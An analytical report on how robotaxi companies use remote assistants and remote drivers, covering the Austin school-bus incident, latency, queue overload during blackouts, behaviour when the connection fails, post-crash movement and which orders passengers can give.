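Remote driving may make more sense for slow vehicles on fixed routes. BSI's *Intelligent transport systems remote support for low speed automated driving systems*, a standard for automated shuttles and delivery vehicles, includes remote driving "under very limited conditions". For a robotaxi in mixed traffic, the evidence so far favours Waymo's narrower tool, with a field crew to handle problems the tool cannot fix.

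### Who starts the contact

At most of the seven companies, the vehicle sends a request and a person answers it. Tesla's staff also respond to riders, but software assigns them to a car, so they cannot connect to one at will. Assigning staff this way protects passengers from idle snooping and makes it easier to trace who did what.

Remote assistance also depends on the car recognising that it needs help. Koopman told AutoVision News that it could become a safety problem if a vehicle failed to call when it should and was "driving confused without realizing it", because the remote staff wouldn't know. A company could let staff start the contact themselves, but Koopman classes anyone whose job is to notice danger and step in as a supervisor, who has to watch continuously. Waymo has far too few assistants on duty for that.

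Some companies do not describe clearly which job their staff do. Zoox wrote that its remote team "monitors the robotaxis in our fleet" but is not "in the loop" until a request arrives. Nuro described remote assistants who "supervise vehicles". A regulator should ask both companies whether anyone would be at fault for failing to notice a problem that the vehicle did not report.

A workable middle course would let staff start contact when they learn of a problem from somewhere else, such as a police call or a weather warning, but limit them to giving protective orders and talking to passengers. KrASIA's *China's robotaxis are creating a new kind of desk job* describes a similar case in Beijing in September 2025. Hail set off the fallback systems of robotaxis belonging to the Chinese company Pony.ai, and the cars pulled over by themselves. A remote assistant, Yu Fei, then spent several hours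 checking that each one had stopped safely and calling the passengers inside.

### Limiting each worker's tools

A company can give remote operators different powers. Waymo's system sends each request only to an available agent certified for that type of request, and an agent's account opens only the tools that match their certification. Agents cannot access the systems that enforce these limits. This is much stronger than a written rule, because an agent trained only in cabin checks has no button for drawing a path. Waymo withdraws certification immediately after a mistake, requires remedial training before the agent returns, and recertifies all agents every six months.

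Tesla also said its system may withhold some functions depending on the vehicle's situation, whoever the operator is. A company needs such limits as well as certification. Certification keeps untrained people from using powerful functions, but a trained operator could still use one at the wrong moment, for example by nudging a car while its doors are open.

Training before certification varies by company. Motional's takes about 60 days and includes closed-course practice. May Mobility's trainees start in simulation, move to live vehicles on non-public roads, and then work on public roads under supervision. In 2025 Waymo had the certification company TÜV SÜD audit its programme against the AVSC best practice. The audit included checking whether staff were assisting the vehicles rather than driving them remotely. SAE International's *AVSC Best Practice for ADS Remote Assistance Training and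 Human Factors* (2026), published on 25 August, adds guidance on staff training, qualification and assessment.

### Whether staff only advise

One way to test whether "advice" is the right word for a remote operator's input is to change only the operator's answer and see whether the car would act differently. Koopman argues that it nearly always would. The ADS would not need to request an answer if its confidence were high enough to act without one, and there would be no point in requesting an answer that made no difference.

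The AVSC best practice states that remote assistance "cannot perform safety critical functions like the DDT" (the dynamic driving task). Koopman replies that identifying an object or reading a traffic signal is part of that task. He is right on the definitions, since SAE International's account of driving includes recognising what is on the road. He earlier called the document "useful and timely" in an interview with AutoVision News, but in *What's the Deal with Robotaxi Remote Assistants?* he now says that it needs a lot of work.

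Waymo's automated driving system (ADS) often sends a request when it could confidently proceed anyway, and it resolves the vast majority of requests before anyone replies, so most requests change nothing. But some replies arrive in time and determine what the car does. Koopman's *Remote Assistants for Autonomous Vehicles* cites a Waymo car that went through a red light in January 2024 after a remote operator's incorrect command, and the school bus case in Austin was similar.

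"Advice" describes a proposed path, which the ADS can check, better than it describes an answer about a traffic light. Tesla's door locks and system reboots are commands. Companies should therefore base operators' qualifications on what a wrong input could cause rather than on whether the operator has a steering wheel.

Koopman would go further and have either the computer or a qualified human driver fully in charge at any moment, with the manufacturer responsible for any bad advice that its computer accepts. Where the computer cannot handle a situation and remote driving is not feasible, which he expects to be common, the car would need a safety driver on board. This would make responsibility much clearer, but it would also end driverless service in many places where a remote operator's two-second answer now keeps a car moving. It is hard to say whether the gain in safety would justify that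 loss without knowing how often those answers are wrong.

### The figures that companies withheld

Markey had asked for two useful figures: how often remote sessions occur per mile or per trip, and what proportion of them change the vehicle's driving plan. All seven companies declined to give the frequency. Waymo called the data a trade secret that would show competitors its engineering progress, and argued that the raw number of requests is not material to understanding its ADS's performance. May Mobility wrote that its rate changes constantly and that the figures could mislead without standard definitions. Nuro cited security, privacy and confidentiality, and Tesla cited trade secrets. Aurora wrote only that the frequency varies.

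Motional came closest to an answer. Unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 and now account for about 6%. This drop shows that its cars have improved at getting round obstacles relative to handling other situations, but not whether they need help less often.

The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey argued that because companies promote their vehicles as a way to eliminate human error, the public should know how much those vehicles rely on humans. It found Tesla's silence especially worrying because Tesla's remote staff can drive the vehicles. Markey had also asked about crashes in which remote staff played a part. Tesla's reply of 26 March did not address that question, although both Austin crashes had already happened. The public learned about them in May, when Tesla stopped redacting its crash reports.

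The companies have a point about the raw count, because a cautious car that often requests help may be safer than one that seldom does. Koopman told AutoVision News that frequent calls might be a concern for cost but not for safety. But Waymo's objection does not apply to Markey's second figure, the proportion of sessions that change the driving plan, because that figure leaves out requests that the ADS resolves by itself. The industry could fix the problem with definitions that May Mobility raised. In *Automated Vehicle Safety*, Correa Jullian, D'Agostino and colleagues (2026) present a framework for deriving safety metrics for heavy automated vehicles that covers both remote operators and safety drivers.

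Regulators will soon need figures like these. Axios reported that Markey had asked the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration to investigate remote assistance. In Washington, DC, a revised bill dated 9 November 2026 would let the city limit remote operators' hours, require them to hold a driving licence and set ratios of operators to vehicles, according to *DC Ties Robotaxis to Rideshare Drivers' Right to Organize* (Rogers, 2026). A sensible ratio would be very difficult to choose without knowing how often the vehicles call for help.

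### Asking the owner first

Robotaxi companies do not generally ask passengers to approve a remote operator's help. By contrast, owners of NEO, 1X's humanoid robot for household chores, schedule the remote sessions and list the tasks, according to Road to VR's *In-home Helper Robot ‘NEO’ Uses Remote VR Operators to Help with Chores*. In these "Expert Mode" sessions, a worker in a virtual-reality headset controls the robot during tasks it cannot do alone.

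Particle.news' *1X Opens Preorders for NEO Home Robot as Teleoperation Raises Privacy Questions* reported that, when preorders opened, 1X said remote workers would need the owner's approval, would see people only as blurred shapes and would have to stay out of areas the owner had barred. Robots in Life's *1X NEO by 1X Technologies* lists the owner's approval as required each time a worker connects. So NEO's remote workers have the highest power on the ladder, but only for a time and purpose the owner has chosen.

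The consent is not entirely free, because early buyers had to accept remote control as a condition of purchase, and an owner who refuses every session has a robot that can do much less. Consent given through an app also protects owners only as well as the software enforces it. TechRadar's *Neo robot sounds like the answer to our home chore prayers* quotes a Reddit user's fear that police with a warrant could make 1X's staff search a home through the robot. A company policy would not prevent that, but a lock that 1X could not open might.

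Consent works reasonably well in a home because the owner bears much of the risk and the robot can stand idle until the owner replies. A car in moving traffic cannot wait for a reply, and its passenger cannot accept a risk on behalf of a cyclist. But for powers that mainly affect the passenger, such as changing the destination, unlocking the doors or looking into the cabin, asking first would usually take only a few seconds. Motional gives its remote staff no access to interior cameras or sound, so they have no need to ask about looking into the cabin.

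## When the remote operator is wrong, late or unreachable

At about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026, a school bus stopped in the right-hand lane of East Oltorf Street in Austin, Texas, to pick up pupils. Its red lights were flashing, and its two stop arms, the hinged stop signs on the driver's side, were extended. An empty Waymo was coming the other way. The street has no divider, so Texas law required traffic in both directions to stop.

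The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates accidents but does not regulate, reconstructed the next moments from video. Its preliminary report, NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), gives this sequence:

1. The Waymo stopped for the bus, the first vehicle to do so.
2. Three cars heading the same way as the bus passed it in the next lane, and the Waymo sent remote assistance a question: "is this a school bus with active signals?"
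3. A fourth car passed the bus, in the lane to the Waymo's right.
4. A remote assistant in Novi, Michigan, replied "No".
5. The Waymo drove past the bus, whose stop arms were still out, and the car behind it followed.

Six vehicles passed the bus in all, and none hit anyone. Unlike several human drivers, the Waymo had stopped, and it drove on only after a person gave it false information.

The NTSB has not yet determined a probable cause. Koopman, in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, expected the final report to take 12 to 24 months, putting it in 2027 or early 2028. Until then the public will not know why the assistant answered "No". Senator Edward J. Markey's office wondered whether the assistant lacked a US driving licence or saw outdated images because of a slow connection. Neither explanation looks strong, because the assistant was in Michigan, not the Philippines, and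 the arms were still out when the car moved off. An image a fraction of a second old should still have shown them.

The wording of the question may have played a part. It combined two questions, whether the vehicle was a school bus and whether its signals were on, so a "No" could have been meant for either. Asking them separately would take a second or two longer, but if an assistant then denied that a large yellow bus was a school bus, the ADS would have good reason to treat the reply as unreliable. The cars that had already gone past may also have made stopping seem unnecessary.

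Waymo's cars had passed school buses before, for a different reason. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo explained that an August 2025 software release had changed how the ADS predicted what other vehicles would do. A car that had stopped for a school bus would sometimes calculate that it was holding the bus up and move off to get out of its way. Between 5 and 17 November, Waymo updated every affected car to prioritise staying still for a bus with active signals over getting out of its way. After the update, a wrong answer from a remote assistant could still cause a car to move off.

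In November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles because most of the violations it had found came after the software fix, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) reports Waymo's statement that it has had no citations since March. NHTSA will investigate what caused the later incidents. It would help to know how many followed an answer from a remote operator, since better driving software alone may not prevent those.

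### Why the veto missed the error

Waymo's letter to Markey describes an ADS designed to refuse unsafe "path suggestions", but the assistant in Austin did not suggest a path.

An ADS keeps a model of the scene, including where the road goes, what each object is, how it is moving and which traffic rules apply. It checks a manoeuvre against this model before the car carries it out. It checks a remote assistant's proposed path in the same way, so it can reject the path if a cyclist is in the way.

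A remote operator's factual answer changes the car's model of the scene. In Austin, the car waited because its model included what might be a school bus with active signals. After the operator answered "No", the model included a vehicle that nobody had to stop for, so driving on could pass the test as long as the lane ahead was clear. The veto may have worked exactly as designed, but with a wrong model of the scene.

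Waymo has not published how its ADS weighs an answer, but a made-up example shows how much one word can do. Suppose the ADS puts the chance that the bus's signals are active at 70%, and treats its assistants as right 99 times in 100. Bayes' rule, the standard way to update a probability on new evidence, multiplies the chance of each possibility by the chance of hearing "No" if that possibility were true:

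- Signals active: 0.70 × 0.01 = 0.007
- Signals inactive: 0.30 × 0.99 = 0.297

The chance that the signals are active falls to 0.007 ÷ 0.304, or about 2%. If the ADS had started with an estimate of 99%, the same "No" would have lowered the chance only to 50%, and the car should have stayed where it was. But at 99%, the ADS would have had much less reason to send the question.

The ADS can check some of a remote assistant's factual answers against its own sensor data. If the assistant reports that a lane is empty but the car's laser sensors detect something solid in it, that is strong evidence against the report. It is harder to check answers about what something means, such as whether a traffic light applies to this lane or whether a man in a yellow jacket is directing traffic.

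### What it costs to catch a wrong answer

A company could require a second opinion from another assistant. The two assistants' mistakes would be related, because both would see the same glare through the same camera and read the same badly worded question. If each gave a wrong answer once in 100 times, both would be wrong more often than the once in 10,000 expected if their mistakes were unrelated. A second opinion also doubles the staff time for each question, and the car has to wait for the slower reply. The company can limit the extra work and delay by requiring a second opinion only for an answer that would release the car from a stop. A "Yes" in Austin would have kept the car where it was, so that answer would not have needed checking.

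A stricter rule would bar remote assistants from cancelling a legally required stop. The car would wait until its own sensors detected that the bus had switched off its lights and retracted its arms, or had driven away. This would have prevented the Austin violation, but only if the rule covered suspected school buses as well as confirmed ones. If it covered only confirmed buses, the rule would not have applied once the assistant answered "No".

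Most of the delay would fall on other traffic. A bus can break down with its lights flashing, and an ADS can mistake a parked coach for a school bus. In either case, the car would block a lane until somebody came to move it. The rule therefore needs an exception that becomes available after a few minutes, and one person's answer should not be enough to trigger it.

The car could also wait whenever its sensors disagree with the remote operator's answer. This would let most useful answers through, but it is hard to decide how much disagreement should count. Because cars tend to send questions when their sensors are unsure, a rule that required strong contrary evidence would catch few errors, and one that accepted weak evidence would make the car ignore many correct answers. A car that keeps waiting also takes up road space and may send another question.

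The strict rule, with two assistants required to release a car that has waited too long, is probably justified for school buses, red lights and railway crossings. One assistant's answer is enough for a bag in the road.

Austin's school district asked Waymo to stop operating while school buses were active, and Waymo refused, according to Koopman. He noted that Waymo could instead have put safety drivers in its cars, or used bus-tracking software to keep the cars away from buses. Routing cars around buses would cost much less than suspending a whole city's service twice a day, and remote assistants would have fewer questions about buses to get wrong.

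### Delay

The companies use "latency" in their letters to mean the time data takes to travel one way between a vehicle and a remote operator. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey collected figures from five of the seven companies. The last column below shows how far a car travels during the reported latency at 35 mph (about 15.6 metres a second).

| Company | Usual one-way delay | Worst case | Distance at 35 mph |
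|---|---|---|---|
| May Mobility | 100–140 ms | 500 ms | 1.6–2.2 m; 7.8 m at worst |
| Waymo, US staff | 150 ms | Not published | 2.3 m |
| Waymo, overseas staff | 250 ms | Not published | 3.9 m |
| Nuro | 200 ms | Not published | 3.1 m |
| Motional | 300 ms to staff, 80 ms back | Not published | 4.7 m and 1.3 m |
| Zoox | Not published | 333 ms | 5.2 m at worst |
| Aurora and Tesla | Not published | Not published | Unknown |

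The figures are not strictly comparable, since Waymo's are medians and other companies may have measured differently.

Data transmission is usually a small part of the wait for a remote assistant, who also has to read the question, look at the images and choose an answer. Waymo describes the total only as "a matter of seconds". A car travelling at 35 mph covers about 78 metres in five seconds.

When the remote operator only gives advice, a late or missing reply matters less than it seems, because the automated driving system (ADS) keeps driving or waiting in the meantime. Motional wrote that its cars are typically stationary or moving very slowly during these exchanges. Waymo wrote that its requests for advice are not designed for avoiding collisions in real time.

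Markey's office criticised Waymo for the extra 100 milliseconds that data takes to reach staff in the Philippines. Waymo had already argued in its letter that the route through the network matters more than physical distance, and that its US centres have the same latency although they are more than 1,000 miles apart. The overseas connection is slower, as the office says, but 100 milliseconds would be only 2% of a five-second exchange. Whether overseas staff know American road rules seems a more serious question.

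A slow answer can be dangerous if the scene has changed. An empty bag will still be empty in ten seconds, but a green light may have turned red. Each answer should therefore include the time of the image the assistant saw, and the ADS should discard the answer after a period that suits the question. Zoox told Markey that its robotaxi would not act on stale guidance that "conflicts with reality", but the robotaxi can notice that a light has changed only if its own sensors can read the light.

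Delay is a much bigger problem for remote driving, because the person is part of the control loop. The image must reach the remote driver, who reacts and sends a command back. Motional does not allow remote driving, but by its figures the two transmissions take 380 milliseconds, in which a car at 35 mph travels about six metres. The driver's reaction time adds to this delay. The driver is also always correcting an error that has since changed, which makes it easy to steer too far and then too far back.

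Markey's office cites a 2019 paper by Stefan Neumeier and colleagues for the claim that a latency of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. The office says no research or federal standard gives a corresponding limit for remote assistance. Tesla, whose staff can drive its vehicles remotely, gave the office no latency figure.

### Crashes under remote control

Tesla's 10 mph cap limits how far a car travels during a delay. In January 2026, a remote driver in Austin hit a barricade at 9 mph, a speed at which a car travels about one metre in 250 milliseconds. A remote operator in Houston hit a hidden tree stump at 2 mph. At that speed a car travels only 22 centimetres in the same time, so delay probably does not explain the crash. A poor view of the ground seems more likely.

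There have been more such crashes since Houston. *Tesla remote operators keep crashing its 'Robotaxis,' data shows* (Lambert, 2026) reported in October that two new filings had brought the total to five. The injuries appear to have been slight. Tesla's account of the July 2025 collision with a metal fence, which Electrek reproduced, lists a minor injury that did not require hospital treatment.

*Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), an independent newsletter article, examined the five reports in November. In four of them, the robotaxi had stopped or could not proceed before the remote operator took over. The fifth gives no reason for the takeover. In two of the five reports, Tesla mentioned the remote operator only in the written account and not in the field for driver type, so a search of that field alone would have found only three.

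The five make up about one in nine of the 43 Tesla robotaxi crashes that Motorhead counted. The data consists of crash reports, so it leaves out the remote takeovers that went well. That is why every remote takeover in it ended in a collision, as Lambert observed.

Motorhead also found that none of more than 2,700 crash reports from Waymo and Zoox since 2021 describes a remote operator driving at the time. This is expected, since neither company lets its remote staff drive. Remote staff could still have contributed to crashes by giving the ADS a wrong answer, because the ADS would still have been driving. A count of crashes would also omit the error in Austin, which caused no collision.

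### Too many questions at once

Even a fast and accurate assistant can help only one car at a time. In the following example, the 70 assistants on duty and the 3,000 cars come from Waymo's letter of February 2026, and the other numbers are made up.

Suppose each car sends a question every half hour, and an assistant takes 30 seconds to answer it. The fleet then sends 100 questions a minute, and the assistants can answer 140. About 50 of the 70 assistants are busy at any moment, so hardly any car waits.

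Then the power fails in one city. Within a minute, 1,000 cars reach dark traffic lights, and each sends a question to the remote operators. The operators answer 140 questions a minute, so the last car in the queue waits about seven minutes. The 2,000 cars elsewhere keep sending questions too.

If each car in the blacked-out city reaches another dark traffic light two minutes after getting an answer and rejoins the queue, the queue never clears, and more than 800 of the 1,000 cars are standing still at any given time. The company would need more than three times as many assistants to keep up.

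A real queue might be shorter, since Waymo says its ADS resolves most questions before anyone replies. It might also be longer, because each question can go only to an assistant with the right certification.

In December 2025, a power cut darkened many of San Francisco's traffic lights. Walford (2026), in *Autonomous & Self Driving Vehicle News*, reported that nearly 1,600 Waymos stalled. Waymo explained afterwards that its cars treat a dark light as a four-way stop but sometimes request remote confirmation first. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day, it said, but the surge in requests created a backlog, and the slow replies added to the congestion. Requesting confirmation is a sensible precaution for a single car, but when hundreds do it at once, the waiting cars become a hazard.

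Moving work to another operations centre, as Waymo does when one has an outage, adds no capacity if the assistants there are busy too. There are better options:

- **Share one answer.** A supervisor could confirm once that a district has lost power and send that fact to every car there. The risk is that one mistake would mislead all of them.
- **Set a time limit.** If nobody replies within, say, 20 seconds, the car could treat the dark light as a four-way stop. This suits only questions for which the car already has a safe rule, and a school bus should not be among them.
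- **Shrink the service.** Zoox told Markey that it monitors how busy its remote staff are, and will make fewer robotaxis available if necessary. This costs fares and leaves people waiting for rides, but it can prevent the backlog from forming.

### When the link fails

If the connection fails completely, remote staff can no longer command or override the car. The ADS must decide what to do, subject to whatever controls people in or near the car can use.

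Five companies told Markey what their vehicles would do if a remote operator did not respond or the connection failed. Interiano wrote that if a specialist does not respond for any reason, an Aurora truck will carry out a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the freeway. A Waymo can keep driving until it finds a suitable place to pull over. A Motional car that loses its connection during an exchange moves to a safe position or stays in one, partly so the company does not lose track of its fleet. Nuro's vehicles come to a safe state after a total loss of connection. Zoox says its robotaxis can operate fully without a connection and can pull over on their own.

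Tesla's letter does not explain what would brake the vehicle if the connection drops while a remote driver is steering. The ADS would have to brake immediately, even though the remote driver may have taken over because the ADS could not handle the situation. A regulator should ask to see a test of this failure.

Markey's office argues that pulling over when the link fails shows how much these vehicles rely on remote staff. Aurora treats the same behaviour as evidence that its trucks are safe without remote staff. Both arguments have some merit, since a vehicle may be able to stop without help but need help to start moving again.

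A stop that is safe for one car may be unsafe when hundreds of cars stop at once. This can happen if a phone network or a company's servers fail, and some of the cars will stop in traffic lanes. Robotaxis run by the Chinese company Baidu stopped in Wuhan in 2026. According to Walford, gridlock in San Francisco on 4 July 2026 led to some vehicles being towed. A car that is not waiting for an answer from a remote operator might do better to finish its trip and then park. The company would temporarily be unable to monitor it, which Motional wants to avoid, but the street would stay open.

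The company also has to decide which of its staff's orders still apply after the link fails. Permissions should lapse, but an order to stay put should remain in force. Someone at the scene then needs a way to lift that order, or the car will block the street until a tow truck arrives.

### Moving after a crash

On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi run by Cruise, which General Motors owned. The robotaxi braked, hit her and stopped. Its ADS wrongly classified the collision as a side impact and began to pull over with the woman trapped underneath, dragging her about 20 feet at up to 7 mph. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits later that month, and General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

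No remote operator ordered that movement. The ADS moved the car to get it out of the traffic lane, which usually makes a stopped car safer, but it had not detected where the woman was.

A Waymo with no passengers hit a nine-year-old girl in Santa Monica, California, on 23 January 2026. According to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), she got out of a car in a queue near her school and crossed the road quickly between stopped vehicles. The Waymo, travelling at 17 mph, braked but struck her with its front right corner, then stopped in its lane almost immediately. She fell, got up and walked to the kerb with minor injuries.

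A remote assistant in Michigan called 911 and later told the car to move to the kerb, where it stayed until the police arrived. NHTSA opened an evaluation of the crash, and the NTSB is also investigating it.

The order of events was better than in the Cruise case because the car stood still until a person became involved. But this was an easier case, since the girl had walked away from the car. The preliminary report does not say how long the assistant waited or what they checked before directing the car to move.

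Waymo's letter, written less than a month later, describes a design that sounds closer to Cruise's. When one of its cars detects a collision, an alert should reach remote staff in about 100 milliseconds so that they can confirm it. The ADS is designed to pull over "with or without this confirmation". This may be safe if the ADS first makes sure nobody is under or against the car, but the letter doesn't mention such a check. A regulator should ask about it, especially because cameras and laser sensors on the roof and sides may not be able to see under the car.

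After any contact with a person, the car should stay still until somebody has accounted for everyone it may have hit. A remote assistant could let it move if the cameras clearly show those people at a safe distance. Otherwise, someone at the scene who can look under the car should decide.

This check would sometimes block a lane for many minutes. On a motorway the car might be hit again from behind, with its passengers still inside, so a company may have to accept a quicker check there. It should decide in advance how quick that check can be, because the assistant who answers the alert will have only seconds to decide.

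## Deciding what a passenger may order

After a crash, passengers may want to get out at once, whatever a remote assistant decides about moving the car. On ordinary trips, they may want the car to stop, pull over, change destination, keep moving, keep its doors shut, drive faster or break a traffic rule. Passengers often know things the ADS cannot detect, for example that a friend is choking. But they can't see everything around the car, and a bad order also endangers pedestrians and other drivers.

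### What riders can order now

Robotaxi companies publish their rules for riders. Waymo's *In-car features* allows riders to use the screens, seats and windows and forbids them to use any other controls. Tesla's *Cybercab Rider Guide* (2026) covers a two-seat robotaxi with no steering wheel or pedals, and Zoox's *Rider Manual* covers a four-seat vehicle.

| Order | Waymo | Tesla Cybercab | Zoox |
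|---|---|---|---|
| Stop in the lane now | Not described | Pull the door lever all the way up | Not described as a rider's control |
| Pull over | Button in the app or on the screen | Button in the app, on the screen or overhead | Button on the screen; staff confirm the request |
| Let me out | Pull the door handle twice | Screen icon or door lever | Kerbside doors once safely parked; emergency handle |
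| Change the destination | In the app | In the app | Not described |
| Keep moving | Cancel a pull-over request | Not described | Not described |
| Keep the doors shut | Not described | Button to close a door, but none to lock it | Not described |
| Drive faster or break a traffic rule | Not described | Not described | Not described |

### Stop here, or at the next safe place

A passenger who shouts "stop" may want the car to brake in its lane or may only want to get out soon. A car travelling at 35 mph can stop gently in its lane in about eight seconds, but it takes nearly a minute to reach the nearest safe kerb if that is half a mile ahead. On a motorway at 65 mph, reaching the next exit two miles away takes almost two minutes.

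A car should normally respond to "stop" by pulling over, because a car standing in a live lane may get hit from behind and its passengers may step out into traffic. A passenger who feels sick may vomit in the car during the extra minute this takes, but a minute is too long for a passenger who smells burning plastic. The car should therefore have a separate control for the few emergencies that justify stopping in the lane.

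Tesla offers both, though the controls are confusing. Pressing the overhead STOP button or the on-screen "Pull Over" button makes the Cybercab pull over. One page of the rider guide reserves the STOP button for emergencies, while another lists it as a way to end a ride when there is no immediate danger. To stop in the lane, a passenger has to pull the door lever firmly all the way up. This also releases the door, so a passenger who wants the fastest stop must open a door while the car is moving. At high speed, the car may pull over instead.

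An earlier Tesla service did not let passengers stop the car in its lane. Not Tesla App's *Tesla’s New Camera Cleaning Feature and the Future of Cleaning Robotaxis* reports that riders in 2025 had "Pull Over" and "Support" buttons, but only the safety monitor in the front seat had "Stop in Lane". Teslarati reported that a monitor pressed it when a delivery truck was parking in front of the car. A Cybercab passenger may need to be able to stop the car this way, but a covered button would be a better control than a door lever.

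Zoox staff speak to the riders to confirm a pull-over request before the vehicle acts on it. This catches accidental presses and lets staff find out whether someone needs an ambulance. But the request then depends on a data link and a free member of staff, and both can be scarce when a whole fleet is in trouble. Waymo's order is better. The car starts looking for a safe spot first, and then the rider can cancel and staff may call to check that everything is all right.

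Waymo's pull-over button is harder to find than it should be because the in-car screen lists it under cabin preferences. In December 2024, a Waymo taking the entrepreneur Mike Johns to an airport in Arizona kept circling a car park while he asked a support worker on the phone to make it stop. Waymo later said the delay lasted about five minutes. ABC News' *Waymo calls police on teens for drinking, shooting toy guns* (2026) links to the case of another passenger, who was stuck inside a Waymo as it drove through a construction zone with police following. Frightened people tend to call for help before they search a menu, so support staff should be able to start a pull-over as soon as a rider asks for one.

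A button's label should match what it does. MOIA, a German ride service that was still testing with safety drivers, has a red "SOS/Stop" button above the seat. According to its help page, the button connects the passenger to the fleet control centre, and riders who misuse it may be excluded from the test. This warning may discourage pranks but may also make an anxious passenger hesitate to press it.

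### Getting out

A taxi driver may refuse to stop on a bridge, but once the taxi has stopped, the driver has no right to keep the passenger inside. Likewise, a robotaxi's ADS should have substantial control over where the car stops, but the passenger should decide whether to get out once it has stopped.

Companies have reason to discourage passengers from getting out, since a door can swing into a cyclist and the car may have stopped in the road. Waymo has told riders that its cars will stop in the road if that is safest, and that riders should then stay inside with their seat belts on and contact support. Zoox opens only the kerbside doors, and only when the vehicle is parked in a safe space. It tells riders to wait for instructions if the vehicle stops unexpectedly, and to use the emergency handle only if staff order an immediate exit or if riders and staff cannot communicate.

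That last rule gives staff too much control in a fire. A passenger who sees smoke should not have to try calling first. Tesla takes a better approach to a smaller problem: the Cybercab won't open a door automatically if it detects something in the way, but a passenger who can see that the path is clear can hold down an icon to open it anyway. A robotaxi could handle traffic similarly, warning that a cyclist is approaching and then letting the passenger decide whether to get out.

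After a collision, Tesla's *Get Support With Robotaxi* advises riders to get out and move to a safe area if they can do so safely, while Waymo has asked them to stay belted in the car unless they urgently need to leave. Leaving makes sense if the car is leaking smoke on a quiet street, but staying is often wiser in the middle lane of a motorway. Staff who can see the approaching traffic through the cameras should therefore base their advice on where the car has stopped.

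A right to leave is also of little use to passengers who don't know how to get out. The Daily Dot reported on riders who believed they were trapped in a Waymo and said that staff let them out only after they threatened to broadcast live. Waymo disputed this, saying that the riders had asked the car to pull over, that it had stopped beside a pavement on a 30 mph road, and that staff never unlocked it remotely. The company said passengers can always get out by pulling the handle once to unlock the door and again to open it.

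Both accounts could be honest. In most cars one pull opens the door, so a passenger who pulls once and gets no result may conclude that the door is locked. Whenever the car stops unexpectedly, the screen should show how to open the door.

### When somebody outside blocks the car

Passengers sometimes want the car to drive on. In January 2026, a man punched the windows of a Waymo in San Francisco and screamed at Doug Fulop and two companions for "giving money to a robot". The three passengers sat there for six minutes, according to San Francisco Download (2026), while support told them to wait. The car left when the attacker stepped back far enough for its sensors to detect a clear path. Police later confirmed Fulop's account.

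Fulop objected that being trapped could not be the policy. Jalopnik's *Passengers Threatened And Harassed In Driverless Taxis Feel 'Powerless' To Protect Themselves* quotes Waymo's options for riders, including calling 911 through the app, talking to support, changing the destination and asking the car to pull over. Jalopnik calls nearly all of them indirect. Pulling over would make matters worse for a rider under attack, and changing the destination doesn't help while someone is standing in front of the car.

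A passenger's order to drive on should never let the car push against a person, because an attacker might fall under it and some of the people nearby may be trying to help. A "get me away" button could instead make the car reverse if the road behind is clear, skip a drop-off where someone is waiting, and head for a busy, well-lit place. It could also call staff, who would check that the person outside was not a police officer before letting the car leave.

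An order to keep the doors shut is the easiest of these to allow. The Cybercab has a door button on the outside and a screen that shows whether the doors are locked, but the rider guide doesn't describe a way for a passenger to lock them. Any passenger should be able to lock the car against people outside, as long as the inside handles still work.

The company may also end a trip that the passenger wants to continue. Benzinga's *Waymo's Solution After Cutting A Ride Short* describes a rider, Sam Schwartz, whose Waymo stopped early because staff had learned of a planned protest. Support suggested he get another ride, "probably Uber or Lyft". Avoiding a crowd that may surround the car is sensible, and a rider has no right to make the company drive into one. But the company should drop the rider somewhere another taxi can reach, and arrange that taxi if the rider is stranded.

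### New destinations, higher speeds and broken rules

Waymo and Tesla let riders change the destination, within limits. Tesla's riders must choose somewhere in the displayed service area. Waymo's *Fully autonomous FAQs* warns that the car may stop in a shop's car park instead of at the front door, but Google's help pages explain how to pick another suggested spot or adjust the spot on a map.

When several people share a car, what each can order depends on which controls they can reach. A Cybercab passenger changes the destination through the app, so normally only the person who booked can do it, but anyone aboard can press "Pull Over" on the touchscreen. This split is sensible because a guest may need to leave but has less claim to redirect a trip somebody else is paying for. Other services are less restrictive. PYMNTS's *A New Kind of Uber* describes a Waymo booked through Uber in Austin,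 where riders could change or add stops on a console between the front seats.

Someone taking a sick friend to hospital may have a good reason to want the car to go faster, but the gain is usually small. Driving five miles at 40 mph instead of 30 saves at most two and a half minutes, and less if there are traffic lights. It also gives the car 78% more kinetic energy in a crash. The passenger can't judge whether the next junction is safe at the higher speed. It is better to change the destination to the hospital and have staff call an ambulance, which may be able to meet the car on the way.

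Waymo has warned riders that its cars follow traffic rules and that trips may take longer as a result. A passenger should not be able to waive a traffic rule, because most rules protect people outside the car. But a passenger may be right that a van blocking the road has broken down and won't move, and should be able to tell a remote assistant.

A passenger can still affect the driving by accident or on purpose. Waymo's rider rules forbid touching the wheel, pedals or gear shifter, and PYMNTS reported that the ride stops if anyone sits in the driver's seat or touches the steering wheel. Waymo treats the touch as a reason to stop, not as steering input for the car to follow.

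### The joystick in the Cybercab

On 7 September 2026, Cybercab passenger Matthew Skrzypczak posted a video of a screen he suspected he was not supposed to see. The screen had a virtual joystick for driving the car by hand. Lambert (2026) reported the discovery the next day in *Tesla Cybercab has a hidden virtual joystick to drive it manually*.

The Chinese article *手动也能开走？！特斯拉Cybercab“隐藏方向盘”曝光* (杰西卡, 2026) describes an on-screen joystick in Tesla's Cybercab, with forward above it, reverse below, and buttons nearby for the brake, horn and doors. At least two passengers had come across a similar screen. Those who tried the joystick got no response from the car.

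Tesla had not explained who may use the on-screen driving controls. 杰西卡 inferred from the videos that they probably require staff permission and are for testing, maintenance and fleet work. This fits both the rider guide, which gives passengers no driving control, and the one known use. On 30 August, a Cybercab parked too far from an Austin charger for the cable to reach, and a worker inside used the screen to drive out of the bay and reverse back in.

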